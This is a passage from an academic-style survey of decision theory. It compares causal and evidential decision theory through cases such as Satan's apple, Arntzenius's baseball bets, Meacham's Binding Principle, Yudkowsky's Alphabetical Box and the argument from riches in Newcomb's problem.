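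It is harder to explain how the hidden desire affects the choice. A strict evidential agent who compares $900,000 with $101,000 will eat chocolate after either soda. If she knows this about herself, her choice is no evidence of which soda she drank, and the 90% figure describes other people. She should then put her chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda at 50% and eat vanilla. Yudkowsky suggests that the soda could work through people's ability to rationalise an answer they already prefer, so the reversal requires an agent who thinks the soda may have corrupted her reasoning. Abram Demski's essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the smoking version of the problem ill-posed and tries to repair it with agents who don't know their own utility functions. The soda is therefore a much bigger problem for evidential agents with limited self-knowledge than for one who knows exactly how she decides.

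Eells concluded that the tickle defence also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She can avoid the charge of inconsistency by choosing as a causal agent would, but then she usually finds the opaque box empty.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes a case in which no amount of introspection would help. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Over two rounds, they show him one bright light and one dim light, in random order. Each light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads; otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

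John now sees a red light. His credence that he faces torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. An evidential agent who cares enough about that difference will pay. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. The evidence comes from John's actual choice, so he can't remove it by noticing a desire beforehand. If he could have bound himself before the first light, he would have bound himself not to pay, since neither policy would have been evidence about the coin at that point.

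### Bets on a baseball game

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a reversal that involves neither a hidden desire nor a loss of memory. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game a bettor must choose one of two bets:

- Yankees: she wins $1 if the Yankees win and loses $2 if they don't
- Red Sox: she wins $2 if the Red Sox win and loses $1 if they don't

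On average, the first bet gains 70 cents and the second loses 70 cents. But just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

An evidential bettor who hears that she will win her bet expects to gain $2 by backing the Red Sox and only $1 by backing the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. She backs the Red Sox either way. A causal bettor ignores the announcement, because her bet does not influence the game, and backs the Yankees every time. In Meacham's ten-game version, the causal bettor expects nine wins and one loss, for a net gain of $7, while the evidential bettor expects one win and nine losses, for a net loss of $7.

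The causal bettor can ignore the predictor only if she doesn't know which bet she is about to make, which Arntzenius assumes in a note. Suppose she knows that she always backs the Yankees, and hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win this game, so by her own rule she should switch. But if she switched, she would win, and the predictor would have been wrong. Meacham's rule would exclude her because it bars anyone whose dispositions would make the story impossible in this way.

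Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent and averages the returns over the wrong population of bets. The choice of population does matter. Red Sox backers win more than other bettors who hear that they will win, and lose less than other bettors who hear that they will lose. They do worse overall only because they hear bad news nine times out of ten. But a two-boxer makes the same kind of comparison when he appeals to dominance. An evidential theorist who compares only bettors who heard the same news needs a reason not to compare only players who face the same box contents.

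Whatever the totals show about which bettor is more rational, the evidential bettor reverses her preference. As Meacham notes, before hearing the predictor she would commit herself to betting on the Yankees, which would be worth $1.40 a game to her. Yet she already knows that she will prefer the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. Once she has heard that she will win her bet, backing the Red Sox is evidence that they will win the game, even though, as with the ice cream, her choice doesn't influence the outcome it is evidence for.

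Arntzenius thinks no rational person's preferences should change in this way. Under his principle of Weak Desire Reflection, someone who expects only to gain information should value an act now at the average of the values she expects to give it later. He compares her later self to a friend who shares her values and initial beliefs but knows more, and whose advice she should surely take. EDT violates the principle because it uses probabilities conditional on acts, and her present conditional probabilities need not equal the average of those she expects to have later. CDT uses her unconditional credences in the causal hypotheses, which do equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Arntzenius shows that CDT therefore satisfies the principle as long as those hypotheses are detailed enough.

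This counts in favour of CDT, but it doesn't answer the charge from Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent's choice changes because she loses her influence over the box, not because she learns anything.

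## Satan's apple: is a theory excused when its followers cannot bind themselves?

A causal agent can want to bind herself even when nobody is predicting her. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Satan makes each offer after half the previous interval, so he finishes within two minutes. Eve values each piece at its size, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, and she values that loss at −10. If she accepts only finitely many, there is no penalty.

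Eve considers the first piece, which is half the apple. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway, so she may as well take this one. If she is going to accept only finitely many, she will keep the Garden even if she takes this one. So she accepts it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have been nine units better off refusing everything, and almost ten units better off taking the first twenty pieces and then stopping.

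This argument assumes that taking one piece does not affect whether she takes the others. If she thought that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it. But when she is sure there is no such influence, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. An evidential agent reasons the same way if her choice about one piece is also no evidence about her choices on the others.

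Eve would be safe if the apple had finitely many pieces. If there were twenty, and she would lose the Garden only by taking all of them, she would take nineteen and refuse the last, because a crumb of apple is not worth the Garden. She could foresee this and take the first nineteen without worry. This reasoning fails in the infinite case because there is no last piece to refuse.

Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her either. When Satan offers the next one, she is free to reconsider, and taking it still looks better than refusing. Even a very firm resolution may not be enough. If she still had a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1.

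She would do much better if she chose all her pieces at once. Adding a piece to any finite selection makes it slightly better, so no selection is best, but she can take a large finite number of pieces and keep the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require someone who makes infinitely many decisions together to take the dominant option in each. If she makes them one by one and can't bind herself, it may require her to take the dominant option every time.

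Eve would pay almost ten units to bind herself to stopping after twenty pieces, although an agent who stopped there unbound would get the same result without paying. By Yudkowsky's test of time-invariance, this makes her dynamically inconsistent, like the causal agent who pays to become a one-boxer. But what happens to Eve depends only on which pieces she takes, not on anyone's response to her disposition, so an agent's willingness to pay for a commitment doesn't show that her trouble comes from being predictable. It is also harder to say where Eve goes wrong. Before the prediction, the causal agent in Newcomb's problem objects to one particular act, taking the second box, but Eve has no particular piece she wishes she would refuse, since adding any piece to a finite selection improves it.

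### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve makes no mistake. They hold that norms of rationality don't apply to whole series of decisions, because people face decisions one at a time, and someone whose every choice is rational can't be faulted. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve and knows he can't influence his colleagues, so he recommends taking piece 37. The others do the same for their pieces, and Eve loses the Garden. On this view, agents like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

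Meacham generalises this into the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position. The principle needs a restriction, since it would otherwise excuse a rule of maximising expected utility when one can bind oneself and minimising it when one can't. Meacham suggests limiting it to rules of the standard form, whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

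What counts as binding also matters. It could be willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out, which is roughly what a resolute agent has. Or it could be an extra option, an act that takes the agent straight to the outcome that a plan would have produced. Meacham argues that the principle needs the extra option. Willpower would not help someone who always follows causal decision theory (CDT). If her plan agrees with the theory at every step, she ends up where she would have without willpower, and if it doesn't, she can't carry it out without violating the theory. With the extra option, Eve can choose at the first offer to take exactly twenty pieces, and CDT ranks this above leaving her later choices open.

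In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an agent who binds herself as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. She may therefore take one box without rationally deciding, in front of the boxes, to take only one.

The principle excuses both CDT and EDT in Eve's case. It also excuses EDT for the baseball bets, since an evidential bettor would commit to the Yankees if she could. Arntzenius, who helped introduce the principle, could then no longer use against EDT his own example of causal agents getting richer than evidential ones. But the principle doesn't excuse CDT when Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent is born, since binding wouldn't help there.

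### Would a coin have helped?

Meacham rejects the principle, arguing mainly from a comparison with an older excuse for CDT. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city where Death looks for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book lists that city and was made up weeks ahead from a reliable prediction. Once the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he would live longer in Damascus. If he decides on Damascus, he has the same reason to prefer Aleppo. He will be unhappy with either decision by CDT's own standard.

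Some causal theorists replied that the difficulty goes away if the man can toss a coin. If Death can't predict the toss, the man has a 50% chance of surviving and no reason to prefer one city to the other. Meacham answers that this is a different problem, with more options and a less capable Death. Being able to randomise would help, but so would knowing everything, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't know everything. He says the same about binding. Pointing out that Eve would have been fine in some other situation doesn't answer the complaint that CDT leads her to disaster.

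In Reed Richter's version of the story, binding would help. The man starts in the desert, an hour's walk from either city and five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He sets off for one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, turns round, and then has the same thought about the other. He goes back and forth for four hours before he has to run for the nearer city, and he could have predicted this at the start. Unlike Eve, he gets into trouble after only finitely many decisions, but his case does involve a predictor.

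Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds that the ability to bind herself is only one of many that would let a causal agent do as well as anyone else. Another is the ability to charm predictors into giving her the money whatever they foresaw, but it would be odd to say that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for lacking charm. It punishes them for the choice it expects them to make. This is a good reply to the claim that agents are punished for being unable to bind themselves, and the point is even clearer in Eve's case, because she loses the Garden for what she actually takes.

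One could instead say that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that lacking this ability is a defect of rationality, but Schwarz has some sympathy for the requirement and accepts the parallel claim about randomising. Most of us, however, are not ideal in this way. If the theory applies only to agents who can bind themselves, it gives no guidance to an Eve who can't, though she still has to answer Satan. If it does apply to her, it implies that she should take the next piece.

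Some of this disagreement is about whether to test acts or decision theories. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) attributes the difference between one-boxing and two-boxing to the same choice. If we change one of Eve's acts and hold the rest fixed, accepting a piece always leaves her better off. But following CDT leaves her nine units worse off than following a theory that requires her to refuse every piece. Anyone who thinks, as Arntzenius and colleagues do, that only single decisions can be rational or irrational will ignore the comparison between theories.

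Meacham does accept a weaker excuse, that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against any one rule if no rule could avoid it unless its followers could bind themselves. The question is then whether some other rule would do better for Eve, who cannot bind herself.

### Rules that recommend themselves

A better rule should at least approve of how its own followers choose. This was Skyrms's idea of a self-recommending rule. Meacham makes it precise using what he calls comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at the time. A rule is self-recommending from the point of view of an agent with certain credences and utilities if the strategies that describe how its followers behave are among those the rule itself ranks best.

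No sensible rule could pass this test from every point of view, because people sometimes have good reason to distrust their later choices. Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe three things about themselves:

- They will update by conditionalisation, which means that when they learn something, their new credences will be their old ones conditional on what they learned.
- Their utilities will stay the same.
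- There is only a negligible chance that they will depart from the rule.

Even with these restrictions, neither theory passes. CDT fails in Eve's case because choosing as causal agents do has a causal expected utility of −9, compared with almost 1 for taking the first hundred pieces and stopping. No strategy is strictly best, so Meacham counts any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit as good enough. If the margin is a millionth of a unit, taking the first twenty pieces and stopping is enough. For EDT, he uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Evidential agents take both and usually get $1,000, although in advance EDT ranks the strategy of taking one box much higher. EDT would also fail in Eve's case, provided her choices are not evidence about each other.

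Meacham finds that both theories become self-recommending if the agents can bind themselves. But being self-recommending doesn't show that a rule brings success, since the causal agent whose predictor acted before her birth also meets that standard.

Yudkowsky's standard of reflective consistency is broader, because an agent can also fail it when somebody punishes her for the rule itself. Meacham's test compares only what agents choose, so two rules that always lead to the same choices must do equally well. Both standards evaluate a rule by its own criteria. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) uses a similar test to argue against many alternatives to expected utility theory, but Eve's case shows that people who maximise expected utility can also have reason to wish that they chose differently.

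### Following the plan that looked best at the start

Meacham's own rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks comprehensive strategies using the formula

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over the ways w that the world might be, ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows strategy S, and iu is her initial utility function. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has a version of each kind. At any moment, she performs the act that the highest-ranked strategy assigns to the problem in front of her.

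She still uses what she has learned. A good strategy will already include betting on heads when she is confident that a coin landed heads. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, she needs neither willpower nor an actual plan. She can meet a problem for the first time and ask what she would have wanted to do about it.

The first version of Meacham's theory uses an agent's initial utilities, so an agent who turns greedy must keep promoting everyone's happiness. The second version uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been. Its advice therefore depends only on her current state of mind and her options, which gives it the standard form that Meacham's definition of self-recommendation requires.

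The theory allows Eve to stop after twenty pieces but doesn't require it, because strategies that stop later are also good enough. Whichever piece she is offered, some acceptable strategy includes taking it, so she could take them all without ever breaking the theory's rule, though the rule never requires her to. A resolute Eve who had planned to stop after twenty would be required to stop.

An obvious objection is that a rational person should do what seems best by her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that if "best" means having the highest expected utility now, the objection assumes the usual theory, and that we should judge a theory by whether its advice is right. But some of this theory's advice is hard to accept. In Meacham's example, an alcoholic should go to the bar even though she expects to start drinking there, because the theory evaluates the strategy of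 going and staying sober as though she would keep to it.

Another drawback appears in a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the opaque box contains the million only if a demon thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. If the predictors are perfect, being a one-boxer in the original problem gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. Schwarz argues from this case that until we know which problem we are likelier to face, we can't tell whether to bind ourselves to one-boxing. But a cohesive agent who initially thought the two problems equally likely should take both boxes in the original even after learning that she will never face the Revenge.

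It is also unclear which credences count as initial. The first ones a person had, presumably as a baby, seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know the date, and so wouldn't know whether Newcomb's predictor had already acted. With a perfect predictor, a plan to one-box gains her $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs her $1,000 if it has been made. On the causal version, she should therefore one-box only if her initial credence that it is still to come is above 1 in 1,000. If the transparent box held $500,000, that credence would have to be above one half. Her choice could then depend on how early in the range of possible dates the predictor acted, which seems irrelevant. The evidential version avoids this, because a strategy of one-boxing is evidence that the predictor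 predicted one-boxing, whenever the prediction was made. But it may also require her to refuse the gum in Solomon's problem, if a strategy of chewing is evidence that she has the gene.

Greene proposes instead that the agent go back to an earlier time, rather than an earlier state of belief. Under his rule, inceptive maximisation, an agent performs an act if it belongs to the plan that would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning. She may use what she now knows about the problem, including how reliable the predictor is. He argues that not just any earlier time will do. Suppose one psychologist gave her a billion dollars if he predicted that she would accept $1,000, and a second psychologist later gave her a million if he predicted that she would refuse it. Refusing was the better plan between the two predictions, but accepting was far better before both of them.

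Greene suggests that "the beginning" should mean the beginning of everything, since it would be arbitrary to treat a prediction made just before the agent's birth differently from one made just after. His agent can then profit from both predictions, but only by following a plan that starts before she existed to make it. As Greene states it, the rule also does not specify what Eve should do, because no plan for eating the apple is best.

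## The alphabetical box: which dilemmas are a fair test of a decision theory

Someone powerful enough can make almost any decision rule fail the test of reflective consistency by threatening the people who follow it. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a mother a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule of taking whatever comes first alphabetically. Taking box A is not enough to save the girl, because the superintelligence can read the mother's thoughts. If she takes box A because she reasons that this will keep her daughter alive, she has weighed the consequences and broken its condition.

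A human mother might be unable to stop herself thinking about consequences. But if she could edit her own source code, she could add an exception that makes her take the alphabetically first box, without calculating anything, during the hour when she faces the boxes. Any agent who weighs consequences and loves her daughter would make this change. She is reflectively inconsistent, because her own rule leads her to prefer a different one. Yudkowsky doesn't think this reflects badly on maximising expected utility, and he would think worse of a rule that kept its followers from making the change.

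In a milder version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically. Alphabetisers then reliably end up richer than people who maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky's case against CDT in Newcomb's problem relies on similar facts, namely that causal agents do worse than one-boxers and would rather have a different rule. He therefore has to explain why such facts count against CDT in Newcomb's problem but not against maximising expected utility in the alphabetical dilemma.

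He requires that the agent do worse systematically and that she foresee it, which excludes plain bad luck. But a gum chewer with the gene from Solomon's problem meets both conditions. She knows she will probably die younger than people without the gene, though giving up the gum would put her at even greater risk. She therefore has no reason to want a different decision rule, even if she wishes she had different genes.

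### What the outcome may depend on

Yudkowsky's solution is to restrict which dilemmas count. Every dilemma has a mechanism, meaning the procedure that works out what each agent receives, and he asks which facts about the agent this procedure uses. He defines two classes:

- In an action-determined dilemma, the mechanism uses only acts that the agent has already performed.
- In a decision-determined dilemma, it uses only which choices the agent makes in decisions she is certain to face, whether or not she has made them yet.

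In either class, the mechanism may also include chance events such as coin tosses.

Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the outcome depends only on the agent's choice, both when the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty and when she collects her money. It is not action-determined, because the predictor acts before she does. Every action-determined dilemma is also decision-determined, since any act she performs is also a choice she makes. The Alphabetical Box is neither, because the daughter's life depends on how her mother arrives at a choice.

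Yudkowsky claims that in an action-determined dilemma, no agent can outperform a causal agent, and causal agents never pay to bind themselves. Eve seems to be a counterexample, because she would pay to bind herself even though nobody predicts her. The claim must be restricted, at least to dilemmas with finitely many choices.

A record of past results can't show which class a dilemma belongs to. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines that make people ill for different lengths of time, depending on their genotype:

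| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | A week | A month |
| Second genotype | A week | A day |

Nearly everyone so far has chosen A and been ill for a week. A few people chose B and were ill for a month, because by coincidence they all had the first genotype. Everyone who made the same choice got the same result, so the outcome seems to depend on the choice alone. But it also depends on genotype, and people who know they have the second one would be foolish to copy the majority. A record of outcomes can also mislead in the other direction. With a 90% accurate predictor, some one-boxers get a million dollars and others get nothing, but Newcomb's problem is still decision-determined because the odds depend only on the choice.

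Nozick's original version fails the test. In a footnote, he specified that if the predictor foresees that someone will decide by tossing a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. So someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads does worse than someone who takes it after thinking. Yudkowsky drops this clause and assumes that the predictor is equally reliable however people decide.

### The argument from riches

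One-boxers end up far richer on average than two-boxers, and two-boxers can work this out before they choose. One-boxers therefore ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards those they expect to be irrational, irrational people will get rich.

This suggests that the predictor dislikes rational people. Yudkowsky replies by describing a predictor who really does dislike the followers of some theory Q, and who leaves the opaque box empty for them whatever they are going to choose. Everyone in that game should take both boxes, including the followers of Q, because leaving the $1,000 behind gains them nothing. Newcomb's predictor ignores people's theories, and would fill the box even for someone who took only one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. Greene, who makes the same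 correction, thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

Joyce's defence of two-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's motives. In his story of Rachel and Irene, a psychologist stops people on their way to the bank on Monday and offers them $1,000. The previous Friday, he put a million dollars into the account of everyone he expected to refuse. Rachel knew she was the type who takes the money, so she had good reason to think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get. She envies Irene's options, because Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Irene took the smaller sum.

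Rachel in effect treats her own type as a fixed background fact, like the gum chewer's gene. Yudkowsky objects that the psychologist responds only to what she is going to choose. The causal theorist agrees, but points out that on Monday she can no longer affect what the psychologist did on Friday.

### Blue eyes and a coin toss

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* develops Rachel's answer with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one only for people he judges to have blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue becomes far richer, although she leaves $1,000 behind each time and Green takes all the money he is offered. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor looks for a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. He concludes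 that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gives people with this property better opportunities, just as the observer does for people with blue eyes.

The comparison with Green may not hold. If he started taking one box, his eyes would still be green, but whether a two-boxer who became a one-boxer would gain the neural property depends on what the property is. If it merely tends to accompany one-boxing, the dilemma isn't decision-determined and Yudkowsky has no reason to count it as a fair test. If having the property is part of being someone who will take one box, she can't become a one-boxer without gaining it. Wells could reply that even then she can't give herself the property by what she does in front of the boxes, because the predictor has already looked.

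Wells also looks for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidential agents still do worse. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecast that she would take the box for free, it turned a light on. If the box holds the bill and it forecast that she would pay, it left the light off. In the other two cases it tossed a coin. Before choosing, the agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

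With a perfect predictor, an evidential agent values her options as follows, leaving out the fee:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Once she sees the light, an evidential agent will pay for the box whatever the light shows, because paying is then better evidence about what is inside. The pattern is the same as in Arntzenius's baseball bets. Because she foresees that she would pay for the box, she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way and gains $1,000 on average. Wells considers the reply that the evidential agent does badly only because she can't bind herself. He answers that the causal agent can't bind herself either, so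 this can't explain the difference.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed defended EDT by arguing that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each. He also described another case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but end up poorer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes Ahmed's central point to be that Wells's two agents are in different situations from the start, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson's strong reply is that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in a similar way, since the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and the one-boxer expects it to be full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidential theorists can't use Newcomb's problem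 against CDT.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. It has already predicted her strategy, and it guesses at random if what she says tells it nothing. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
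| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, a player who follows evidential decision theory says "down", because saying it is evidence that the demon expected it and will guess correctly, which gives her 44. But her answers always reveal how the coin landed, so she averages 42. A player who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT always says "up", so the demon has to guess at random and she averages 127.

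Which player ends up richer depends on the payoff of 400. If it were 50, the evidential player would still average 42, but Gallow's player would average only 39.5. Neither player considers this payoff when the coin lands tails, the only time they choose differently. Weatherson concludes that the argument from riches is about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, while CDT and EDT both evaluate acts by what can still follow from them. He therefore thinks evidential theorists cannot consistently use the argument. He leaves open whether people whose theories do take the whole game into account can use it.

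### Which players face the same choice?

Both sides accept that comparing two people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* illustrates this with a dinner where the host gives causal theorists an excellent menu and offers evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists' better meal doesn't show that they are better at choosing, because they had better options.

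Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, works out the disagreement through a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. They imagine playing many times against a 90% predictor. The opaque box is full in nine out of ten of Erica's games but in only one out of ten of Chloe's. Each act would earn the following averages:

| | In the games one-boxers face | In the games two-boxers face |
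|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-boxing | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree on every number in the table but compare different ones. Erica compares the $900,000 she earns in her games with the $101,000 Chloe earns in hers. Chloe compares the acts within each column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 better.

Chloe's way of comparing has trouble with another game, in which $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player not to choose. If the predictor is 80% reliable, someone who always picks the black door averages $20 but would have averaged $80 in the same games by picking white. The reverse is true for someone who always picks white, so both choices seem irrational. Gallow has Chloe conclude that rational people are distinguished by the wealth they create, not the wealth they have. On this view, she should compare how much each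 act improves on its alternative in the games where she would choose it. The two doors then do equally badly, so she may pick either. Two-boxing still beats one-boxing, because two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing gives it up. This lets the causal theorist keep a link between rationality and wealth, but Erica has no reason to accept it unless she already agrees that Chloe shouldn't take credit or blame for what is in the box.

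The philosopher Adam Bales thinks the argument ends in deadlock. On his view, a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances are the same except for their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Causal theorists say that a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, so on their account comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair because the contents of their boxes differ. If making a difference includes giving evidence, the comparison is fair. Anyone who uses the argument against CDT must therefore reject the causal account of making a difference, which already means rejecting CDT.

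Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion. He counts two people as facing the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, and admits he can't justify this without begging the question. But he thinks evidential theorists, who require only that the two people have the same information, can't justify their standard without begging the question either. Supporters of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Soares, go further and count people as facing the same choice even if they have seen different things in the boxes.

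Ahmed tries another way to break the deadlock. He argues that two-boxers can't say they never had a chance of the million if they accept what philosophers usually say about Frankfurt cases. In these thought experiments about free will, someone is ready to stop an agent if she is about to choose differently, but he never has to act. The usual view is that his readiness alone removes her opportunity to choose differently. Ahmed's argument doesn't affect a causal theorist who rejects that view.

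Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. In Elga's play *Newcomb University* (2020), a causal theorist called Causey keeps touching special electrical outlets, each of which has scanned his brain. If an outlet predicted that he would touch it, touching it gives him a shock and not touching it would give him a worse one. If it predicted that he wouldn't, touching it would play a pleasant tune. Touching is better in either case, but he always gets a shock, while freshmen and cats walk past unharmed. His evidential colleague Evidentia then prepares to shoot a visitor with a stun gun. A device has predicted whether she would do this, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks last week. Evidentia thinks she is being kind. Both professors seem irrational at first, but their situations differ only in presentation. Elga concludes that supporters of either theory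 must explain why an intuition against it is misleading.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene proposes to judge decision theories first by their success, as researchers judge medicines by whether patients recover rather than by axioms about what a good medicine must be like. A decision theorist would run the trials in imagination, assuming that the agents' beliefs match the real chances and that they can think for as long as they need. The payoffs must also not depend on which theory an agent holds, just as researchers testing a flu treatment must not poison the patients who take it. Greene finds it odd to think that, once we remove every difference in ability, belief and luck, some agents could still do worse because they are more rational.

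In such a trial, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing would do better in Newcomb's problem, and those whose theory recommends smoking would do better in the smoking lesion problem, because an agent's theory doesn't affect whether they have the lesion. But two-boxing would do better in Newcomb's problem if the trial tested acts instead of theories, so Greene's method depends on the further view that decision theories are the proper thing to test.

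Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent was born. He says such cases test whatever produced the agent, because the agent's theory came too late to influence the prediction. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with his earlier rule of inceptive maximisation, which evaluates plans from the beginning of everything.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He measures a theory's performance by the average utility a population would have if everyone in it were made to follow that theory, for instance through education. This avoids comparing people who already differ in other ways. If we taught everyone in Bluecomb to take one box, their eyes would stay the same colour and each of them would lose $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander finds that the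 best theory depends on what the prediction responds to. Teaching people to one-box fills their boxes if the predictor detects what they have learned, but loses them $1,000 each if it relies on facts that education doesn't change.

So it matters a great deal which of these predictors is more realistic. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that someone could build a Newcomb's problem with present technology, because the predictor only needs to be accurate enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. It could use statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages, grades and birthplaces. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in such a case. Yudkowsky's standard doesn't count against this verdict, since a mechanism that uses someone's age and grades is not decision-determined.

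Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which would give her the causal reason to take one box that Cooper and colleagues describe. If he is right, CDT gives a good answer at both extremes. A predictor in between is a harder case for him, such as an old friend who knows how the agent reasons and would notice if she changed her mind about Newcomb's problem. The friend would respond to her disposition without simulating her.

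### Does the standard already favour one-boxers?

Yudkowsky defines a decision-determined dilemma without referring to any decision theory or assuming which choice is rational, so this part of his standard is independent of the dispute. The definition excludes the Alphabetical Box, the predictor who dislikes the followers of Q, and Nozick's penalty for tossing coins. A two-boxer can agree that all of these would be poor tests of how well someone chooses. The standard also does not simply favour EDT, since evidential agents do worse than they could in Newcomb Coin Toss and Weatherson's game, which are both decision-determined.

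It is much harder to show that doing badly in a decision-determined dilemma reflects badly on an agent's rationality. Yudkowsky calls a dilemma fair if he would think less of an agent's rationality for doing worse in it than others do. This judgement about which dilemmas to count doesn't follow from the definition of the mechanism, so a causal theorist can choose to count only action-determined dilemmas. Yudkowsky himself admits that there is something fair-sounding about holding people responsible only for what they have actually done. Gloria's success in decision-determined dilemmas also proves little, because he defined her as the agent who does best in them.

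He does have a reason to prefer the wider class. It includes every action-determined dilemma, and its mechanisms use nothing about the agent except her choices, so an agent who performs well in the whole class loses nothing in the ordinary cases. This is a good reason to be interested in such an agent, but it won't convince Rachel. The extra dilemmas are exactly those in which someone has responded to a choice before the agent makes it, and Rachel denies that she can still affect that response.

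The boundary also depends on what we count as a choice. If the mother in the Alphabetical Box can rewrite her own code, we could count the rewriting as one of her acts and say that the superintelligence spares her daughter because of that act. The dilemma then looks action-determined, and she handles it well by maximising expected utility. If an agent can change how she makes decisions, there may be no sharp line between her decisions and the way she makes them.

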